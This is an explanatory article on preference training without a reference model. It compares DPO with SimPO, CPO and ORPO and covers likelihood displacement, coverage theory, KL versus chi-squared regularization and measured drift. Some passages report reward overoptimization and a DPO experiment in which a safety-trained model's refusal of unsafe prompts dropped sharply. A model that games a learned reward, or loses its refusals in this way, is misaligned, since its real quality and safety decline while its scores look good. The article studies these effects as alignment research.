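# What is lost when preference training drops the reference model: drift, degenerate outputs and capability loss, weighed against the savings

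## What does the reference model do, and which methods train without it?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using pairs of answers, one better and one worse. This usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The standard method for training directly on preference pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. Several later methods, including SimPO, ORPO and CPO, do not use a reference model.

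Leaving out the reference model saves memory and computation. It also removes the only part of DPO's loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that compares the model with its starting point. A model trained this way might lose skills or collapse into repetitive text, even while its training loss keeps improving. How serious this risk is depends largely on what the reference model contributes to the loss.

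### Pairs, probabilities and distance

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") that a human or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected response $y_l$. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many experiments in this field, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by an AI judge. Training normally starts from the SFT model. Ideally that model also wrote the responses in the pairs, but many researchers reuse public pairs that other models wrote.

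A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually so small that researchers work with its natural logarithm. If a model gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.18 and a log-probability of −1.71, or an average of −0.43 per token. Log-probability falls as a response gets longer, so a long answer nearly always has a lower log-probability than a short one of the same quality.

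KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over responses that the first distribution generates:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence of the trained model from the starting one is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence of the starting model from the trained one is 0.51 nats. The two directions also affect training differently, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

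DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to score responses, and then adjust the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes distance from the reference model. In the two-answer example, suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β = 1. A model that stays at 50/50 scores 0.50. A model that always answers A gets the full reward but loses 0.69 to the distance penalty, so it scores 0.31, which is worse than no training at all. A model that answers A 73% of the time gets the best possible score, 0.62. With β = 0.1, the best model answers A almost always.

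Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to penalize distance from the reference model. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a model trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

### The DPO loss

The penalized objective has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

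$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The 73% above comes from this formula. Nobody can use it directly on real text, because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned it round and solved for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice in which the probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

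$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the log-probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to a response y, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, whose weights never change. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. β is the constant from the RLHF objective, and researchers usually try values between 0.01 and 0.5. Each term in square brackets, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward, which is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was at the start.

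The reference model is normally the SFT model. When the SFT model that produced the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The loss constrains KL divergence only implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes. It has no term that measures the divergence directly.

### One number per pair

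Regrouping the logarithms shows how little of the reference model the loss actually uses. For a single pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\Big)$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

The reference model has billions of weights but contributes only one fixed number, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, to each pair. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, derive this form and interpret $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ as a target margin that varies by pair. The trained model's gap between the two responses has to exceed the reference model's gap.

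In an example pair, both responses are 100 tokens long, and the reference gives the chosen one a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. The starting model therefore assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, and with β = 0.1, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is −1. Before the first training step, the model and the reference are identical, so the argument of σ is 0 for every pair in the dataset, whichever response the starting model favors. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ of the negated argument, so all pairs start with the same weight, 0.5.

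Now suppose training moves the log-probabilities to −118 for the chosen response and −113 for the rejected one. The argument becomes 0.1 × (−5) + 1 = 0.5, so DPO's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, even though the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This can happen because the implicit reward depends on how much each response's log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model.

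### The case for removing it

The simpler of the two usual arguments for dropping the reference model is that it saves memory and processing time. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) objects that DPO needs twice the memory, to hold two models, and twice the processing time, to run both. That is true of a basic implementation, but because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. As Lambert notes, this takes the second model out of memory.

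The other argument is that DPO trains with a reference model, but the finished model writes answers without one. Its choice of words is guided roughly by its own average log-probability. Meng and colleagues checked how often DPO's implicit reward agrees with that quantity on the UltraFeedback training set. Among pairs that the reward ordered correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one. They suspect that this mismatch holds DPO back.

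The figure is less damning than it looks, because a pair can become a mismatch by improving, as the worked pair above did. Any loss that measures movement from a starting point will leave some pairs in their original order, so the mismatch is the anchoring effect itself. Only experiments can show whether it makes the answers worse.

### Three losses without a reference

CPO, which Xu and colleagues designed for machine translation, makes the most literal deletion. They replace the reference with a uniform distribution, one that gives every response the same probability, so that $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is zero for every pair. Then they add an SFT term:

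$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)-\ell_\theta(y_w)$$

The second part of the CPO loss, the SFT term, is the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen response. The first part depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a model can widen that gap while both become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. The SFT term penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability. Xu and colleagues derive it from a requirement that the model stay within a small KL divergence of the distribution of preferred responses. CPO therefore constrains the model to stay close to the preferred responses in the dataset, but not to the model it started from.

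They also prove a theorem to support dropping the reference model. Up to a constant, the loss with the uniform reference is an upper bound on a DPO loss, so lowering the first also limits the second. But the reference in that DPO loss is an ideal model that already matches the preferred data perfectly, whereas ordinary DPO uses the SFT model. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about dropping the usual reference.

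SimPO keeps neither the reference nor an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

SimPO differs from DPO in two ways. It divides each response's log-probability by the response's length in tokens, $|y|$, and uses the resulting average, $\bar\ell_\theta(y)=\ell_\theta(y)/|y|$, times β as the reward. It also replaces DPO's $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ with a target margin γ, one positive constant for the whole dataset. SimPO uses the average because total log-probability penalizes length. When the chosen response is longer, a loss on totals forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences just to put that response ahead. In SimPO, β only scales the reward and no longer sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Meng and colleagues settled on β of 2.0 or 2.5 and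 γ between 0.3 and 1.6 in their four main settings, and on β = 10 and γ = 3 in a later one. They argue for the design from intuition and experiment, and a derivation from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning came later.

The earlier pair shows the effect of the constant. Its average log-probabilities at the start are −1.20 for the chosen response and −1.10 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the argument of σ is 2 × (−0.10) − 1 = −1.2, which gives the pair a weight of 0.77. A pair whose chosen response starts ahead by 0.6 nats per token has a weight of 0.45. DPO would start both pairs at 0.5. From the first step, SimPO gives the most weight to pairs where the starting model assigns the rejected response a higher average log-probability, which helps if the labels are right and hurts if they are noise.

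ORPO begins from a different observation. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset, and watched the probability of the rejected responses rise alongside. Imitation teaches the general manner of an answer, and good and bad answers share much of that manner. Their remedy is to keep the imitation loss and add a mild penalty on the rejected response:

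$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\omega(y_w)-\omega(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\omega(y)$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the exponential of the average log-probability $\bar\ell_\theta(y)$, roughly a typical per-token probability. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ORPO runs on models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. The SFT term does more here than in CPO. It turns a raw pretrained model into one that answers questions, so ORPO can merge SFT and preference training into a single stage, which leaves no separate SFT model to serve as a reference.

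Many later experiments instead run ORPO after a separate SFT stage. Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT models as every other method, partly for fairness and partly because ORPO scored better that way. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) suspected that ORPO's separate SFT term is redundant after an SFT stage, because the odds term, when written out, already contains $-\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)$. "ORPO" in a results table can therefore mean a one-stage or a two-stage method, and the two drift from different starting points.

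### Length-normalized DPO

SimPO changes two things about DPO at once, so a plain contest between them cannot show what the missing reference does. Length-normalized DPO is the more useful comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\beta\big[\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

*Tulu 3* (2024) traces length-normalized DPO to the original DPO paper and reports that good settings for it came only with the SimPO work. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the method as SimPO with an adaptive margin, which replaces the constant γ with β times the difference between the reference model's two average log-probabilities. In the worked pair, that margin is −0.2, against SimPO's +1. They expect the adaptive version to overfit less and suffer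 less from wrong labels because it puts relatively less pressure on close pairs.

The relation also runs the other way. A reference that gave every token the same probability would give every response the same average, and the averages would cancel. SimPO is length-normalized DPO with that know-nothing reference, plus a constant. (Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise treat SimPO as having a uniform reference.)

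Meng and colleagues ran all three methods on two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. They scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo and the win rate is corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. On the version trained with a simple SFT stage, DPO won 15.1% of comparisons, length-normalized DPO 21.0% and SimPO 21.5%. Length normalization gave nearly all of SimPO's gain over DPO even with the reference kept, which is some evidence against the mismatch argument. On the off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version, the figures were 26.8%, 21.7% and 32.1%, so adding length normalization while keeping the reference lowered the win rate.

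They explain this by saying that the first dataset had a strong length bias and the second did not. That accounts for why normalization didn't help in the second case, but not for the loss of five points, or for the five-point gain by SimPO, which also normalizes. The constant margin gives a cleaner result. Removing it from SimPO lowered the score from 21.5% to 16.8% on the first model and from 32.1% to 30.9% on the second. Adding such a margin to DPO made no difference on the first (15.2%) and hurt on the second (23.0%), as one would expect if $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ already gives DPO a margin.

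### The wider family

Four older or parallel methods recur in the experiments. RRHF and SLiC-HF train without a reference. Both combine an SFT term with a ranking loss that drops to zero once the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one (RRHF) or higher by a constant δ (SLiC-HF). IPO keeps the reference and replaces the logistic function with a squared error, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, and penalizes overshooting it. KTO also keeps the reference but trains on single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. It compares each response's implicit reward with a baseline, an estimate of the model's current KL divergence from the reference.

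The table uses the versions of these losses that Meng and colleagues trained. Of the five methods without a reference model, only SimPO also lacks an SFT term, so it is the clearest test of training without either.

| Method | Reference model | Length normalization | SFT term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | per pair, from the reference |
| Length-normalized DPO | yes | yes | no | per pair, from the reference's averages |
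| IPO | yes | no | no | per pair, from the reference, plus a constant target |
| KTO | yes | no | no | none between responses; a KL baseline for each |
| SimPO | no | yes | no | constant γ |
| CPO | no | no | yes | none |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes | none |
| RRHF | no | yes | yes | none |
| SLiC-HF | no | no | yes | constant δ |

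## Why could a model drift when the loss no longer mentions its starting point?

SimPO's loss, like the preference part of CPO's, can fall while both responses become less probable, and SimPO has no SFT term to discourage this.

### Two endings with the same loss

Suppose two responses are each 100 tokens long, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The starting model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −0.9, so the argument of σ is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. The table shows two possible outcomes of training for this pair. Its last column gives the loss under DPO, with β = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference.

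| | Chosen, average | Rejected, average | Change in chosen response's total | SimPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | −0.9 | | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Ending A | −0.7 | −1.5 | +10 nats | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Ending B | −1.6 | −2.4 | −80 nats | 0.44 | 0.001 |

In ending A, the model has become more likely to write the chosen response and much less likely to write the rejected one. In ending B, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 80 nats, which makes the response about 5 × 10³⁴ times less probable than at the start. Its typical per-token probability has dropped from 0.45 to 0.20. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so other tokens have gained what the chosen ones lost. The loss is the same whether those tokens form a better answer or a meaningless one.

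An SFT term would separate the two endings, since CPO's adds 70 to the loss in ending A and 160 in ending B. A reference model only subtracts a fixed offset of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the argument of DPO's σ is 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 7 in both. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a property of a family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that apply some function to the gap between the two log-probabilities. The reference model only changes the function. DPO's KL anchor therefore limits the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their common level, a much weaker constraint than its derivation from a KL-penalized objective suggests.

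When the two responses differ in length, DPO's loss can improve even as both become less likely. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the log-probability of every token falls by 0.5 nats. The chosen response's total log-probability falls by 50 nats and the rejected one's by 100, so the gap between them shifts by 50 nats in favor of the chosen response and DPO's loss decreases. SimPO's loss doesn't change, because it uses the average log-probability per token, which falls by 0.5 nats for both responses.

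### What the reference still changes

Meng and colleagues compare the gradients of the two losses in an appendix to the SimPO paper. Written with the margins γ and $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, they are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[s\,\big(\nabla\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s=\sigma\Big(\gamma-\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

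$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[d\,\big(\nabla\ell_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad d=\sigma\Big(\gamma_{\text{ref}}-\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

In DPO's gradient, the reference model appears only inside the weight $d$, which scales the update from each pair without changing its direction. No part of the gradient pulls the model back toward its starting point. Because the weight stays positive, the update from a pair shrinks but never reverses.

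The reference does affect when the push fades. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1 once training has widened a pair's gap by 22 nats, whatever the gap was at the start. SimPO's weight reaches 0.1 when the gap itself is 1.6 nats per token, or 160 nats for 100-token responses, so the widening needed depends on the starting gap. The pair in the table would need another 150 nats, and a pair whose chosen response begins 10 nats behind would need 170.

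Much of the apparent reason to expect more drift from SimPO comes from the settings. DPO with β = 0.01 would keep pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart for 220 nats. Without the reference, the stopping point no longer depends on where each pair began. β and γ determine how far away it is, and a larger γ moves it further out. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell.

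DPO adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a response, so long responses produce larger updates. SimPO averages them instead, as does length-normalized DPO.

The reference model has its largest effect in an ideal case, where the data compare every possible response with every other often enough to reveal each preference rate exactly, and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO loss then has a single best solution, which is the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities of the compared responses can't all fall together, because the data cover every possible response and the total is fixed.

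With CPO's uniform reference, the preference part of the loss would lead to a model whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β) alone. Two equally good answers would get equal probability, even if one was a million times less likely under the starting model. Gibberish would be a larger problem, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about e¹⁰³⁷ 100-token strings, nearly all of them meaningless. The reward for sensible text would have to exceed the reward for nonsense by hundreds of times β to outweigh their number. A reference model already gives those strings very low probability. SimPO's averages and constant margin give its optimum a different form, but that form doesn't include the starting model either.

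Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so training never gets near either optimum. The result of a reference-free method still depends on the starting model because training begins there and moves in small steps. Meng and colleagues measured a reasonably small KL divergence after SimPO training, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### Likelihood displacement

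Razin and colleagues call the pattern in ending B likelihood displacement, where the training loss has fallen but the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower than before training. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, the prompt asks the model whether it agrees with a statement, and each answer is one token. After a round of SFT, they trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single such prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The chosen token's probability always fell at some point in training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes"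 over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

A model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A preference loss moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the parts their vectors share cancel, and the loss can move the hidden vector in a direction unrelated to that meaning.

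A toy model with two-dimensional vectors shows how the chosen token can lose probability. The chosen token "No" is (−1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (−1.5, −0.5), and a third token, "Yes", is (1, 0). With a hidden vector of (−2, 3), their probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, 0.5), and adding six times this difference to the hidden vector moves it to (1, 6). "No" is now much more likely than "Never", which lowers the loss, but the probabilities have become 0.12 for "No", 0.004 for "Never" and 0.88 for "Yes". Razin and colleagues also prove that with one prompt and one-token answers, the chosen token cannot lose probability if the hidden vector stays fixed and only the token vectors change.

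For longer responses, a score called CHES uses the model's hidden vectors to measure how similar the chosen and rejected responses are. On the UltraFeedback pairs, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, in exactly the predicted order, and subsets with low scores produced a rise. Pairs with high scores often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one.

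In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained with DPO to favor refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which made the pairs very similar. The model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training rewarded only refusals. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further.

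Both models were trained with a reference model in the loss, so displacement comes from training on differences rather than from dropping the reference. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same joint fall under SimPO. The theory of Razin and colleagues suggests that SimPO's length normalization changes which pairs are affected, because dividing by length adds an upward push on the chosen response when it is the shorter of the two and a downward push when it is the longer.

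Pal and colleagues had noticed the fall earlier and attributed it to pairs that differ by only a few words. Meng and colleagues give an arithmetic example, in which changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5" reverses the label. But Razin and colleagues found that word-level similarity did not predict which pairs caused displacement. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its log-probability under the reference model. It would penalize ending B but not ending A. This requires the reference's log-probability for the chosen response by itself, which cancels out of the comparison in ordinary DPO.

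The probability of the chosen responses can fall without making the model worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings, and compared their answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher log-probability did not reliably win more often, and very wide gaps between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses were associated with lower win rates. Models that gave the chosen responses a high probability recalled facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied output and did better on new prompts.

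They propose two warning signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. One is a drop in the entropy (the evenness) of those ten probabilities, which suggests that other tokens have overtaken the chosen ones. The other is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes output more random and can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Developers can track both without a reference model.

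### Responses that no pair contains

Whether displacement does harm depends on responses outside the dataset, which a loss computed on fixed pairs does not directly control. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this in a theorem about coverage, the extent to which the reference model's responses include what another model might write.

Their counterexample has three responses. The reference model produces only the first two, each with probability 0.5. A model that gives those two 0.45 each and the third 0.1 has the same gap between the first two, so DPO's loss cannot rule it out. Its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because the reference gives the third response zero probability. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a million, the divergence would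 be about 1.06 nats.

RLHF avoids this because it computes its KL penalty on text that the current model writes. Once the model begins to produce the third response, the penalty includes it. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward never exceeds $R'$ in size, the divergence after RLHF is at most $2R'/\beta$. RLHF therefore needs coverage only of models within that distance of the reference, whereas DPO and IPO need coverage of every possible model.

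The proofs assume that true rewards are bounded, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the training responses are sampled from the reference model. They also assume that both methods learn the reward accurately, on average, for such responses. For RLHF, they further assume that the learned reward is bounded. Developers can enforce this bound by clipping, while DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit. Without the bound, the same counterexample would apply to RLHF as well.

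The negative result is also a worst case. It shows that some model satisfying the accuracy condition is arbitrarily bad, but not that ordinary training from the SFT model would ever produce it. The positive result for DPO is weak, because its error bound grows with a constant that must be at least one divided by the reference's probability for any response. For the chosen response in the table, that is e⁸⁰. Song and colleagues do not analyze SimPO, but they conjecture that the problem extends to other losses on fixed pairs, and the reasoning carries over directly.

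One remedy, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the current model's own unlabeled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Both comparisons keep the reference model in the DPO part, so they isolate the value of the added penalty.

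The same paper describes a case in which it is desirable for both responses to become less probable. Suppose three responses, poor, middling and excellent, are evenly spaced along one feature and equally probable at the start. The data contain only the poor and middling responses, and the middling one is preferred. If training multiplies the odds of middling over poor by e², a model that is linear in this feature also multiplies the odds of excellent over middling by e². The probabilities become 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The chosen response has lost most of its probability to a better one absent from the data. The same extrapolation led from "No" to "Yes" in the toy model. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether quality keeps rising in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one.

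### Is KL divergence strong enough?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty, even when training enforces it, is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its real quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this pattern for DPO, IPO and SLiC in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

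KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and a logarithm grows slowly. In the example above, the third response rose from one in a million to 0.1, a 100,000-fold increase that added only 1.15 nats. Chi-squared divergence in effect averages the ratio itself, so the same response would add 10,000. The KL penalty therefore allows much larger increases in a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best KL-penalized model can make a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more probable than the reference does. Under the chi-squared penalty, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

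Their method, χPO, keeps the reference model and changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO takes log z of the ratio $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips the result. Another example with a few possible responses shows why this could matter. The reference gives a safe response, worth 0.5, a probability of one half. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. One is worth 1 and the other 0. The remaining response is worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which of them is good.

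With n = 100 and β = 0.1, a wrong guess leads DPO to raise the probability of the worthless rare response from 0.005 to 0.60 and lower that of the safe response from 0.50 to 0.40. χPO with the same β puts about 0.03 on the rare response and 0.93 on the safe one. A larger β would protect DPO from the wrong guess but leave more probability on the other worthless response. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every value of β, and show that adding an SFT term does not restore the guarantee. An SFT term did prevent the damage in the refusal experiment, but this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case.

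χPO's guarantee requires enough data only around the model that one hopes to match. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, bounded differences in implicit reward, and a model flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. For preferences that do not follow a Bradley–Terry reward, they prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee.

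The dispute with Song and colleagues is narrower than it appears. They concede that a probability ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded, and they conjecture that RLHF therefore could not match the stronger guarantee. The two papers differ in whether they change where or how training measures distance, but both find DPO's existing anchor inadequate in the worst case, so neither proves that SimPO gives up a guarantee that DPO had.

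In experiments by Huang and colleagues, DPO performed much worse when the anchor was present but very weak. They trained a 1-billion-parameter summarization model with DPO and with χPO. At β = 0.05, after one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. By the gradient formula, DPO's weight on a pair at β = 0.005 drops to 0.1 only after the gap has widened by about 440 nats, so the reference model did almost nothing to limit the training.

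## How far do models trained without a reference move, and does distance predict forgetting?

Neither DPO's loss nor SimPO's prevents a model from moving far from its starting point. Researchers have measured how far trained models move, but they averaged over different kinds of text, so the results are hard to compare.

### What the measurements average over

KL divergence is an average over responses, so the measured value depends on which responses are used. Meng and colleagues used the chosen responses from held-out preference pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues sampled answers from each trained model and summed the differences in log-probability between that model and the SFT model. Two later studies of forgetting measured the divergence of the starting model from the trained one, which averages over responses the starting model would write.

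Suppose the starting model gives three possible answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. After training, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The probability B lost has all gone to C, which is not in any preference pair. The KL divergence is 1.32 nats when averaged over the trained model's answers and 0.74 nats when averaged over the starting model's. The log-ratio on the chosen response alone is zero because A's probability did not change, so it misses the shift from B to C.

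The average log-ratio on chosen responses can be negative, as in ending B of the earlier example, where it would be −80. Comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at each position avoids negative values, but it still covers only positions in the chosen text, and likelihood displacement moves probability to other text.

Distance summed over a response grows with the response's length, so 50 nats is a much larger change for a 100-token answer than for a 1,000-token one. Comparing distances within one experiment is safer than comparing absolute figures from different papers.

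### SimPO's drift at different values of β

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, after a simple SFT stage, with DPO and SimPO at several values of β. SimPO's KL divergence stayed reasonably small. Raising β lowered the divergence for both methods, and DPO's fell more at the higher values.

β affects how far SimPO moves from the reference model, even though that model isn't in its loss, because β also affects how soon the push on a pair fades. With γ = 1, SimPO's weight on a pair drops to 0.1 when the preferred response leads by 1.6 nats per token at β = 2, but by only 0.32 at β = 10. As β grows, the amount by which DPO needs to widen a pair's gap shrinks toward zero, but SimPO still has to reverse every pair that starts in the wrong order. That would explain why a high β held DPO closer to its starting point.

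A smaller β could raise the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 even though the model diverged further from the reference. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to a weak reference model isn't worthwhile, but they mention that a large β, such as 10, worked better in some other settings, including one with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The SimPO paper gives three reasons why the method's divergence stays low without a reference model: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and a general tendency of large language models to learn new data without losing old knowledge. The experiment varied only β, so it doesn't test any of these reasons.

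### A grid search over three losses

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, which took about 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on 256 GPUs. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness. To imitate a released model that is given prompts unlike its training data, they tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, a separate dataset with similar aims. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

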